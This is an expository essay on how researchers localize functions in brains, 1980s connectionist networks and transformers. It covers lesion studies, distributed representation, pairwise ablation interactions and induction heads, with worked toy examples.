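These recordings exposed a mistake in Munk's localization that lesions had not. Munk was right to link the occipital cortex to vision, but he assigned it too large a function by taking it to be the place where visual processing happens. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from its cells in the 1960s, the cells seemed only to distinguish edges. Other researchers then found areas further forward that responded to motion, color, shape or the identity of objects.

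Gall made a different kind of mistake about the cerebellum. He thought it was the organ of the reproductive drive, mainly because of differences between male and female skulls in humans and other animals. Flourens found that birds with a damaged cerebellum could no longer coordinate their movements. Coordination isn't a step in the reproductive drive, so Gall had assigned the cerebellum the wrong function altogether.

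Researchers discover the two mistakes in different ways. A lesion can reveal that a region was assigned the wrong function, because the animal loses an ability that the hypothesis didn't mention. Lesions are much less useful for revealing that the assigned function is too broad. Destroying the occipital cortex does disrupt vision, so Munk could have repeated his experiment many times and become more confident each time. He lacked a test that separated the steps of seeing from one another. Bechtel and Richardson call both mistakes false localization.

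### The visual cortex

Felleman and Van Essen (1991), in *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*, counted 32 areas in the macaque monkey's visual system, of which 25 were mainly visual and seven were association areas with extensive visual input. Each area could in principle send a connection to the 31 others, which makes 992 possible connections. Anatomists had reported 305 of them, or 31%, and Felleman and Van Essen thought the true figure was closer to 40%. Most connections ran in both directions.

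Even the list of areas was partly provisional. Felleman and Van Essen describe five kinds of evidence for identifying an area, including its connections, its appearance under a microscope and the responses of its neurons. Ideally all five would agree, but researchers had identified most areas by only one or two. The largest group in Felleman and Van Essen's table was areas whose identification was still open to debate.

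Felleman and Van Essen nevertheless found a good deal of order. The cortex has layers, and the layers where a connection starts and ends indicate whether it runs up the system, down it or sideways. They used this evidence to arrange the areas in ten levels. About 10% of the pathways and relationships didn't fit cleanly, though many of these may reflect errors in the data. One of the more convincing exceptions involves areas 7a and MSTd. The connection from 7a to MSTd appears to run down, but the one from MSTd to 7a appears to run sideways, so no assignment of levels fits both. Claus Hilgetag and colleagues later reanalyzed the database and confirmed a strong hierarchical order, but found about 150,000 arrangements that fitted the data equally well.

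Researchers often describe the visual cortex as if signals only ran up the levels. In this description, early areas detect edges, later ones combine them, and separate branches deal with what an object is and where it is, which would make the visual cortex a clear complex localization. But Bechtel points out that the visual system has as many backward projections as forward ones, and even more sideways ones. He adds that functional accounts often neglect the backward and sideways projections because nobody is sure what they contribute.

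About 80% of the cortex's connections stay within an area, so they outnumber connections between areas by four to one. This is some evidence that the areas are separate, but the ratio is far below the hundred to one of the heat example. It also doesn't measure how much effect each connection has, so counting connections can't settle how separate the areas are.

Bechtel describes the brain's organization as a small-world network, which combines local specialization with short routes across the whole system. Two quantities define it. The clustering coefficient is the fraction of possible connections among a node's neighbors that exist. The characteristic path length is the average number of connections on the shortest route between two nodes. Both are high in a regular lattice, where each node connects only to those nearby, and low in a random network. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz found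 in 1998 that redirecting a small percentage of a lattice's connections at random greatly shortens the routes while preserving most of the clustering.

This explains how an area can specialize without becoming isolated. Bechtel also thinks that brains usually acquire specialized areas by duplicating existing tissue, which then differentiates, rather than by joining parts that once worked alone. If so, there is no reason to expect that the areas were ever independent, as the subassemblies in Simon's parable were.

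Still, a small-world network could be a complex localization if its long connections only passed finished results between areas. The visual cortex is an integrated system only if those connections help determine what an area does. The retina offers a simple example of the difference. A strongly active retinal neuron reduces the activity of its neighbors, so each neuron's response depends on the contrast between its patch of the image and the surrounding patches. Someone who stimulated one neuron while its neighbors were silent could mistake it for a simple brightness detector.

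Bechtel argues that the same is true of brain areas, and that the operation an area performs varies substantially with its interactions. He still wants to localize operations, but he would describe them in relation to the rest of the active brain. The recordings that revealed areas for motion and color don't show whether he is right, because researchers made them with the surrounding connections in place. A more direct test would be to silence the backward connections to an area and see what its neurons then respond to. If they responded to the same things but more weakly, the area's function would be largely its own, whereas a response to different things would mean that the rest of the cortex normally helps determine it.

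## Connectionist networks of the 1980s and distributed representation

Researchers who built artificial neural networks in the 1980s could measure the strength of every connection and alter connections one at a time, because their networks were small and ran on a computer. Nobody has done either for all the connections in a monkey's visual cortex. Bechtel and Richardson discuss these networks in chapter 9 of *Discovering Complexity* and conclude that a system can have a mechanistic explanation even when nobody can divide its task into operations and assign those operations to parts.

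Supporters called the approach connectionism, or parallel distributed processing. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002), in *Connectionism and the Mind*, cognitive scientists revived it in the early 1980s from work of the 1940s and 1950s, as an alternative to models that treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols. A connectionist network consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation:

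activation = f(weight₁ × input₁ + weight₂ × input₂ + … + bias)

The bias is a constant, and f is usually an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Hidden units lie between the input and the output. The usual training method, backpropagation, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in the output and adjusts the weight accordingly.

### Mechanism without functional decomposition

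The reasoning behind chapter 9's conclusion can be reconstructed from the book's general account of mechanism. In the second chapter, Bechtel and Richardson define a machine as a set of interrelated parts that each perform their own functions and together produce the machine's behavior. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts and their organization, and shows how they produce the behavior.

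In a watch or a fermentation pathway, the parts produce the behavior because each performs a step of the task. In a network that pronounces written words, the parts are the units and connections, and the weights are their organization. Anyone who knows the weights can calculate what the network will do with any word, so the behavior follows from the parts and their organization, and the explanation is mechanistic. But it doesn't assign steps of the task to parts. Every hidden unit adds up its inputs and applies the same function to the sum, which isn't a step in reading aloud in the way that splitting hexosediphosphate is a step in fermentation.

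Bechtel's definition in *Dynamics and Decomposition* is stricter, since it requires a mechanistic model to make components responsible for "performing specific tasks for the system". A connectionist network would meet this requirement only if adding up numbers counted as a specific task, and then almost anything would. The looser standard seems preferable, because it would be odd to deny that a computer program with a complete list of its parts and connections is a mechanism. Bechtel and Richardson also point out that what people accept as mechanistic changes with the machines they know, from clockwork to servomechanisms and computers.

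Bechtel and Richardson place connectionist networks beyond integrated systems, in a later part of the book called "Emergent Mechanism". But the two seem to differ in kind as well as degree. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel associates complex localization with processing that runs in one direction, and integrated systems with feedback. Many connectionist networks have no feedback, so they would be easy to decompose if feedback were the only obstacle.

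Connectionist networks are difficult for a different reason. A biochemist can recognize what an enzyme does as part of fermentation, but has to look at the rest of the pathway to see why it matters. A hidden unit's arithmetic can be fully understood in isolation, and the unit follows the same rule inside the network as outside it, so it passes White's test of causal law modularity perfectly. But a researcher learns almost nothing from this rule about how the network pronounces words.

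This applies to individual units. A group of units, or a pattern of activity across them, might perform a recognizable operation even if no single unit does.

### What "distributed" means

Plunkett (1988), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, contrasts networks that represent knowledge diffusely with localist ones, in which a single node stands for an entire concept. "Diffusely" can refer to at least two properties, and a network can have one without the other. The first is that an item is spread over many units, and the second, called superposition, is that many items share the same units or weights. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in *Distributed Representation* that superposition is the essence of distribution.

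A network with two input units and two output units is enough to show the difference. Suppose that it has to produce the pattern for "yellow" when given "lemon", and the pattern for "green" when given "lime". The patterns are arbitrary, and to keep the arithmetic simple the output units only add up what they receive:

- lemon (1, 1) → yellow (4, 2)
- lime (1, −1) → green (2, 6)

One set of four weights can store both pairs. Each weight is the sum of a share for lemon and a share for lime.

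| Connection | Lemon's share | Lime's share | Stored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 → output 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Input 2 → output 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Input 1 → output 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Input 2 → output 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 |

For lemon, the outputs are 3 + 1 = 4 and 4 − 2 = 2. For lime, they are 3 − 1 = 2 and 4 + 2 = 6. Both answers are right, and every weight contributes to both. If a researcher ablates the connection from input 1 to output 1, lemon gives (1, 2) and lime gives (−1, 6), so deleting one connection damages both memories.

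If the input patterns are instead (1, 0) for lemon and (0, 1) for lime, the weights from input 1 become 4 and 2, and those from input 2 become 2 and 6. Yellow and green are still patterns over both output units, but each weight is now used for only one fruit. Deleting the two weights from input 1 therefore removes the memory of lemon and leaves lime intact. Both versions distribute the outputs, but only the first superposes the memories in the same weights.

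*Distributed vs. local representation* lists another property, equipotentiality, which a representation has when any portion of it can stand for the whole item. Lashley used the same word to describe the cortex. The lemon and lime network lacks this property, because output 1 alone can't give the complete pattern for yellow.

Superposition may not be special to connectionism either. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* argues that other models also superpose concepts when they represent each concept as a collection of features, because different concepts can share a feature. More recently, Anthropic has divided distributed representation in transformers into composition and superposition, which have different properties and compete with each other.

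None of these properties prevents a network from having functional parts. Bechtel and Abrahamsen devote a chapter to DISCERN, Risto Miikkulainen's system that reads short stories, paraphrases them and answers questions. It has separate networks for parsing sentences, parsing stories, generating text and producing answers, along with a lexicon and a memory for stories. It represents words as patterns over many units and develops these patterns during training. DISCERN is therefore a complex localization whose parts use distributed representations. However, Miikkulainen designed the division into parts, so DISCERN doesn't show that training would produce such a division.

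### What researchers found inside NETtalk

NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg published in 1987, is a better test because nobody assigned roles to its hidden units. It learned to pronounce English text, which is harder than looking up each letter in a table because a letter's sound depends on its neighbors, as with the *c* in "cat" and "city".

NETtalk received seven letters at a time and predicted the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units that described how a speaker would produce the sound, for instance with the lips or with the voice. After training on 1,024 words of transcribed speech, the network got about 95% of the sounds in those words right, and 78% in a further 439 words from the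 same speaker.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg then examined the hidden units and found that a few had an obvious role, including one that responded only to vowels, but most helped represent several regularities. Only about a fifth of the hidden units were strongly active for any given input, but this was still far more than a localist network would need.

They found more order by looking at whole patterns of activity. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as *c* with the sound of *k*, they averaged the activation of each of the 80 hidden units over every occurrence, which gave them 79 lists of 80 numbers. A cluster analysis repeatedly joined the most similar lists until all 79 formed a tree. The main division in the tree was between vowels and consonants. Vowels were grouped mostly by letter, while consonants were grouped more by similarity of sound.

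This is good evidence that the hidden layer organizes its patterns in a way that people can recognize, but weaker evidence of functional decomposition. Cluster analysis produces a tree from any set of numbers, even random ones, so the tree is informative only because its branches match a distinction that the analysis wasn't given. The match is also partly expected. The output units take their input directly from the hidden units, and similar sounds require similar outputs, so training tends to give similar sounds similar hidden patterns.

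The tree also doesn't show that NETtalk first classifies a letter as a vowel or consonant and then uses the result. The network has only one hidden layer, so no later hidden layer could use it. A researcher could test whether the distinction affects the output by shifting the hidden pattern for a consonant towards the average vowel pattern and checking whether the output becomes more like a vowel. Without such a test, the clusters are better evidence of what NETtalk represents than of the operations it performs.

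### Whether such a network can contain a belief

Philosophers disputed what this kind of organization would mean for human minds. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like a widely distributed network, then people don't have beliefs in the ordinary sense, a view called eliminativism. They took no position on whether memory works this way. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes theirs as the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism.

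According to Ramsey and colleagues, people ordinarily think of beliefs as separate states that have content and can cause other beliefs and actions. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. He could have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. People assume that one of these is what actually happened.

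To give an example of a memory for which such questions have no answer, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, Network A, on 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with a total of 73 weights and biases. Eight input units represented the animal and the other eight the property. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

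Many weights and all four hidden units help produce each answer, and each weight and unit helps with many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of Network A represents the proposition that dogs have fur, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of that proposition caused a particular output. They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but no difference corresponded to the added proposition. They could have trained any number of other networks to store the fact that dogs have fur, and they argue that these networks would have nothing in common that connectionist theory could describe.

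The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks. Swapping two of Network A's hidden units, along with all their connections, can change as many as 36 of the 73 numbers without changing what the network computes. Ramsey and colleagues also don't report starting both networks from the same weights, so some of the differences may be unrelated to the added proposition about fish eggs.

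Defenders of beliefs, including the philosopher Andy Clark, replied that cluster analysis can find what such networks have in common. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained versions of NETtalk from different random starting weights, the final weights differed greatly, but the hidden patterns fell into much the same groups. If networks that store the same facts group their patterns alike, they share a property that psychologists could use in a general law, even though no list of weights would reveal it. This is a good answer to the claim that the networks have nothing in common, but it doesn't yet explain what a single belief is or how one belief rather than another could cause an output.

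Ramsey and colleagues considered a related proposal, that a belief is a pattern of activation across a network's hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units have activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12, apparently in percent. A critic might treat these as the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space and say that this point is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time.

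The critic can say instead that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the dispositions for different propositions depend on the same weights and can't be separated. So nobody could say that one was active while another was idle, as one can with Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train.

The lemon and lime network is a counterexample to the general form of this argument. Every weight takes part in both answers, but when the input is lime, lemon's share of the weights contributes 2 − 2 = 0 to output 1 and 1 − 1 = 0 to output 2, so the memory of lemon has no effect on the answer for lime. A researcher could also subtract lemon's share from all four weights. The network would then lose its memory of lemon but still give exactly the right answer for lime, much as Henry forgot only where his keys were.

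This works because the input patterns for lemon and lime are orthogonal: multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. If lime were (1, 0), lemon's share would add 2 to output 1 and 1 to output 2. Network A, by contrast, has a nonlinear hidden layer, and "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" share six of their eight active input units, so separating its memories might be impossible. But Ramsey and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a hidden system of separate representations and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They think critics need to show that such a system is likely. That demand is reasonable for Network A but not for distributed networks in general.

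Even if Network A has no separate beliefs, it could still have functional parts. Its task requires some hidden unit to respond to a combination of animal and property. For example, "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have fins" are true, while "Dogs have fins" and "Fish have legs" are false. If the network only added a score for the animal to a score for the property, the two true propositions would have the same total score as the two false ones, so the true ones couldn't both score higher than the false ones.

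The input codes allow a simple solution. The third input unit is on for fish and off for dogs and cats. Properties of dogs and cats turn on at least four of the last eight input units, while properties of fish turn on at most three. A programmer could build a network with two hidden units, one that responds when a dog or cat appears with a mammal's property and one that responds when a fish appears with a fish's property. The output would be "true" if either was active. This network would answer all 17 propositions correctly, as well as "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which Network A also got right without having been trained on them.

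Each of the two hidden units in the hand-built network performs a recognizable operation, but neither represents the proposition that dogs have fur. A network can thus divide its task among its parts without storing its facts separately. Training may have produced a similar solution in Network A, or a much messier one. Ramsey and colleagues didn't investigate this, because they were looking for parts that represented single propositions.

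## How to tell which category a part of a transformer falls into

A researcher looking for functional parts in a trained network needs some idea of what would count as evidence for one. Philosophers have begun to apply work on biological mechanisms to this problem, but they have mostly asked whether networks can be decomposed at all. Sorting the parts into Bechtel and Richardson's categories requires more specific tests.

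### What philosophers have said about dividing networks

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2026) argues that interpretability researchers already decompose and localize much as biologists do. Rabiza also discusses recomposition, a step that Bechtel and Abrahamsen described, in which researchers build a working model from the parts they have identified.

One of Rabiza's two examples is a circuit in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. In 2021 Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied ten neurons in the network's fifth layer that respond to curves. They traced the connections back to the input and sorted the earlier neurons into families, some that detect lines and others that detect short or crude curves. Then they set the weights of a blank network by hand to match this description and showed both networks the same artificial images. The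 handmade curve detectors responded much like the trained ones.

This looks like a complex localization, because the families perform different operations and later ones use the results of earlier ones. Recomposition is a demanding test, since nobody could work out which weights to set from a vague account of the parts. But the circuit covers only the first five of InceptionV1's 22 layers. Rabiza accepts that success with a small subsystem doesn't guarantee success with a whole network, and leaves open whether large networks are more like systems that nobody can decompose because each part's function depends so strongly on many others.

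That description is too broad to work as a test. A curve detector's behavior depends almost entirely on the line detectors that feed it, yet Rabiza counts the curve circuit as a successful decomposition. A better test would distinguish ordinary dependence on inputs from dependence that makes a part impossible to understand on its own.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. They point out that neurons, weights and attention heads often don't match any meaningful function. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without treating one level as the real one. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should do the same, and judge a division by how well it helps them understand, predict and change a network's behavior. The best division may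 therefore depend on whether the goal is to control a model's output or to detect deception.

If Williams and colleagues are right, a category applies to a network only under a particular division into parts. The curve circuit is a direct localization of curve detection if a researcher treats it as a single part, and a complex localization if the researcher divides it further. Once the division is chosen, researchers can still discover facts about the network, such as whether removing one of its parts damages a given ability. Williams and colleagues don't say how to distinguish a network that is hard to divide from one that somebody has divided badly.

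Complex localization can look the same as an integrated system. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) describe a model that classifies both an animal and its color. Its mechanisms for the two tasks look entangled in the original layout, but they separate when the researchers restructure the model without changing what it computes.

A smaller example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the animal signal is 5 and the color signal is 3. One neuron holds their sum, 8, and another holds their difference, 2. The next layer recovers the animal signal by adding the two neurons and halving the result, and the color signal by subtracting the second neuron from the first and halving the result. If a researcher ablates the first neuron by setting it to 0, the recovered signals are 1 and −1, so both tasks fail. But the researcher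 can still remove the animal signal alone, even though each neuron mixes both signals. Subtracting 5 from each neuron changes the animal signal to 0 and leaves the color signal at 3.

### Removing two parts at once

Ablating parts in pairs gives a simple measure of how much they depend on each other. Let loss(A) be the amount by which a model's score on some task falls when a researcher removes part A. The interaction between A and B is then

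I(A,B) = loss(A and B removed) − loss(A removed) − loss(B removed).

Geneticists make the same comparison when they delete two genes separately and then together. Here are three toy systems that each score 10 when intact:

| System | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive parts | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Chain | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Redundant parts | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |

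In the additive system, A contributes 6 points and B contributes 4, regardless of what the other does. In the chain, A identifies which country a sentence is about and B supplies that country's capital, so removing either one makes the answer wrong. In the redundant system, A and B both identify the country, and a later part needs the output of only one of them.

A programmer could write each of these systems in a few lines of code, with A and B following the same rule at all times. A nonzero interaction therefore shows only that the damage from losing one part depends on whether the other is still there, not that the system is integrated.

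The measure is still useful for catching mistakes that are easy to make with single ablations. If two researchers each removed a different part of the chain, both would see the ability disappear and could wrongly report a direct localization. In the redundant system, they would see no change and could wrongly conclude that their parts did nothing.

An interaction of zero is ambiguous too. Suppose a model answers half the prompts in a test with the chain and half with the redundant system. Removing A ruins the answers to the first half and doesn't affect the second half, so the average loss is 5. The average loss is also 5 after removing B, and 10 after removing both. The average interaction is zero, as it would be for two additive parts worth 5 points each. Looking at individual prompts would reveal the difference.

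The size of the interaction also depends on the choice of score. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.8, and removing either part alone halves it, removing both may leave 0.2. The losses in probability are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, so the interaction is −0.2. If the score counts halvings instead, the losses are 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction is zero.

Someone could measure the interaction between every pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small and look for blocks, as in Simon's example of the heated building. This would take 10,296 double ablations. But testing pairs would miss a set of three redundant heads, because removing any two of them would not reduce performance, and there are 487,344 sets of three to test. So researchers usually need to guess which parts belong together before they start.

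### A part's function and its role

A part's "function" can mean its input–output function, which specifies its output for every possible input, or its role, which is what that output contributes to the behavior of the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Cummins defined function in the second sense in 1975, as a part's contribution to a capacity of the system that contains it.

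A transformer's weights are frozen after training, so each component's input–output function is fixed, but its role can still vary. For example, some attention heads in GPT-2 small contribute little to a task until a researcher ablates other heads.

Rathkopf (2013), in *Localization and Intrinsic Function*, shows what goes wrong when researchers name a brain area after its role in one task. Everyone agrees that the brain has no area for the tennis forehand, and Rathkopf argues that this is because no brain area has a behavioral task as its principal function. His main example is the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. By 1984 there were already 20 theories of what it does. Researchers who made rats find a platform hidden under cloudy water concluded that it maps space, while those who saw injured rats fail to freeze when in danger concluded that it inhibits behavior. Experimenters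 can always invent another task, so they can keep adding roles to the list indefinitely.

A more general label doesn't solve the problem. Some researchers have proposed that the hippocampus predicts sequences, but others think the whole brain does this, so the label wouldn't explain what is special about the hippocampus. Language models are an extreme case because they are trained to predict the next token, and every useful component helps with that.

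Rathkopf suggests a different form of description: "the function of brain area A is to transform signal S in manner W". For a transformer, researchers know W exactly because they have the weights, but they lack a short description of it, such as "copies the most recent name". They can test such a description on texts unrelated to the task where they found the part.

Rathkopf's formula does include some context. He allows the description of S to include where the signal comes from and where the brain uses it, so two areas with identical local anatomy can have different functions.

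Bechtel and Richardson count a system as integrated if the organization of the whole helps determine the functions of its parts. If they meant input–output functions, no component of a trained transformer could belong to an integrated system, because a component's weights fix its input–output function and nothing outside the component can change them. Examples like the last enzyme in fermentation, which matters because it restores NAD, suggest that they meant the parts' roles in the system.

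The criterion for integration is most useful if it concerns how much of a part's role a researcher could work out by studying the part alone. For a transformer, this means seeing how the part responds to ordinary inputs without seeing what later parts do with its output. The more a correct description of the role has to mention the state of other parts, the more integrated the system is. Some dependence on the whole is not enough, because even a gear in a watch has its role only because of where it sits, and every system would then count as integrated.

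By this standard, a system can be a complex localization even if one part's effect depends completely on another part. Suppose one part of a model outputs +1 for a favorable adjective and −1 for an unfavorable one. A second part outputs −1 if the adjective follows "not" and +1 otherwise, and the model multiplies the two outputs to judge a film review. The first part's output for "good" pushes the verdict up in "the film was good" and down in "the film was not good". But in both sentences it indicates whether the adjective is favorable, and the second part has an equally simple description, so this is a complex localization.

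Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this kind of context-sensitivity. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0* argues that most complex biological systems have contextual features and global constraints that violate localization and decomposition. *Getting over Atomism* criticizes "holist inferences", which conclude from context-sensitivity, dynamic interaction or dependence on a network that functional decomposition fails. The film-review example supports this criticism because it is context-sensitive but easy to decompose, though it doesn't show that most real systems are like this.

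### Whether a computation without feedback can be integrated

Integration in biology usually comes from feedback. In *Mechanism and Biological Explanation*, Bechtel (2011) argues that a sequence of operations can't explain how an organism maintains itself, because self-maintenance requires cycles with positive and negative feedback. In *Organization and Biological Mechanisms*, he points out that these cycles are easy to miss in diagrams of fermentation, which put the reactions that form them beside the main pathway.

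A transformer has no such cycles while it processes a given text. A component in layer 6 can affect later layers, at its own position and at later positions in the text, but never an earlier layer. Ablating the last layer therefore leaves the first layer's outputs unchanged, whereas blocking the last reaction in fermentation eventually stops the first.

When the model generates text, it runs in a loop, adding each new token to the text and then processing that token from the first layer up. For example, it might write that 17 × 24 is 340 + 68, and then read those numbers to add them. But each pass through the loop carries little information. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, which amounts to less than 16 bits, whereas its residual stream has 768 numbers at every position. Researchers can also read what passes through the loop, or cut it by supplying a finished text.

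Training involves another loop, because what an early head learns depends on how later layers learn to use its output. This explains how the parts came to fit one another, but it doesn't tell us how intelligible each part is after training.

Normalization also lets components affect one another. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer's attention heads, before each MLP layer and before the final prediction. Suppose, in a simplified version, that part A contributes (3, 0), part B contributes (0, 4), and the model divides their sum by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher removes B, the length falls to 3 and A's contribution after normalization rises from 0.6 to 1, even though A's output hasn't changed.

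Normalization can also create the appearance of redundancy. If the score is the sum of the two numbers, the intact model scores 1.4. It scores 1 without A, 1 without B and 0 without both, so the interaction is 1.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 = +0.6, even though A and B don't duplicate each other's information. The effect is smaller when other components supply most of the vector. Such an interaction is little reason to call a system integrated, because normalization changes the strength of a part's contribution but not its direction.

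There is a better case for integration without feedback. Suppose that a model has to name one of four capitals, and that parts A and B each output a 0 or a 1:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A = 0** | Paris | Tokyo |
| **A = 1** | Rome | Cairo |

A distinguishes Rome from Paris when B is 0, and Cairo from Tokyo when B is 1. Although A follows a fixed rule and information flows in only one direction, nobody could properly describe A's contribution without mentioning B. So a computation can be integrated by the criterion about roles even if it has no feedback. A researcher could also treat A and B as a single part that identifies the capital, which would be easy to understand from outside. The integration would then be inside that part, and would still matter to anyone trying to explain how the part works or to delete one capital without affecting the others.

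### A checklist

The following checklist is based on Bechtel and Richardson's definitions, but its use of interactions, its test for integration and its application to transformers are new to this report.

1. **Specify the capacity, the texts and the score.** Include unusual texts and failures. Williams and colleagues recommend studying both, because different algorithms tend to break down in different ways.
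2. **Ablate the part, then look for other parts whose removal does the same damage.** Every link in a chain is necessary, so a direct localization also needs evidence that the one part does the whole job.
3. **Ablate parts in pairs, and check individual prompts.** A negative interaction suggests a chain and a positive one suggests redundancy, but normalization or the choice of score may also be responsible.
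4. **Describe each part from its own responses, then predict what it will contribute in new contexts.** If the predictions hold and the parts perform different operations, the system is a complex localization. If the descriptions work only when they mention what other parts are doing, it is integrated to that extent.
5. **Rebuild the behavior from the descriptions where possible.** A failure means that something is missing, which could be a part, an interaction or a detail of what a known part does.
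6. **Try another division before concluding that the system is integrated or has no functional decomposition.** The parts that the designers named may be the wrong ones.

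## Induction heads and other attention heads named for one function

Researchers have named many attention heads after something they do. The best known is the induction head, which helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If token B followed token A earlier, and A has just appeared again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. A name like this looks like a direct localization because it implies that one head performs a whole function.

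### How an induction head works

Suppose a model has read "Doctor Reyes smiled at Doctor" and has to predict the next word, and suppose that each word is one token. If an attention head simply looked for the current token, it would find the first "Doctor", but the useful word is the one after that. An earlier head therefore has to prepare the text:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a record of that token to the residual stream. The position of "Reyes" now holds the information that the word before it was "Doctor".
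2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token with these records and attends to the position where they match.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, "Reyes", into the current position's vector, which raises the probability that "Reyes" comes next.

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Match with "Doctor"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor | none | no |
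| 2 | Reyes | Doctor | yes |
| 3 | smiled | Reyes | no |
| 4 | at | smiled | no |
| 5 | Doctor (current) | at | no |

An induction head and the earlier head it relies on form a small complex localization. The two heads perform different operations, and each can be described briefly without mentioning the other's state. The later head uses the earlier one's result, so ablating either should stop the repetition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe the mechanism as a pair of heads in different layers, but the name "induction head" refers only to the second.

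Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the two descriptions in a comment published alongside the paper. In two-layer models without MLP layers, he replaced each head's attention with an idealized version and measured how much of the head's effect on prediction remained. When the previous-token head attended to exactly the previous token, 99% of its effect remained. When the induction head attended only to exact matches and to the first token of the text, about 65% remained. Allowing for cases where two tokens in a row repeat recovered another 10%, which still left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained, even in a tiny model.

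The same behavior can also come from a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head attends from the second "Doctor" to the first and copies the first one's position, which is 1. The induction head then adds one and attends to position 2. A test that only checks whether a head continues repeated sequences doesn't distinguish between the two mechanisms.

### Induction heads as an explanation of in-context learning

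Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to predict what comes next, without any change to its weights. If they are right, this would be a direct localization of a very broad capacity in one kind of component.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads by their behavior, because the mechanism could not be read off the weights of large models. The paper tests each model on a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. The sequence has no grammar or meaning, so a model can predict the second copy only by using the first. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it gives to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence. An induction head must also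 raise the probability of the token it attends to.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting the model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text from its error at the 50th. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability at position 500 that it gets at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, in models of every size that had more than one layer. One-layer models, which have no earlier layer where a head could prepare the text, didn't form induction heads or show the rise in in-context learning.

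In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that a simple equation using batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, and that model size makes no difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that when a modified transformer is trained on a minimal task, its weights can change in only 19 independent ways. Three of these accounted for the emergence of the induction head.

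But induction heads and in-context learning may appear at the same time because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a head could compare the current token with previous tokens without help from another head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. The ablations were stronger evidence. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models rested on correlation. They also noted that larger models might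 form other kinds of cooperating heads in the same period, and that these might contribute more.

Later summaries often leave out the difference between small and large models. For example, the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the mechanism as "widely considered a fundamental building block of in-context learning".

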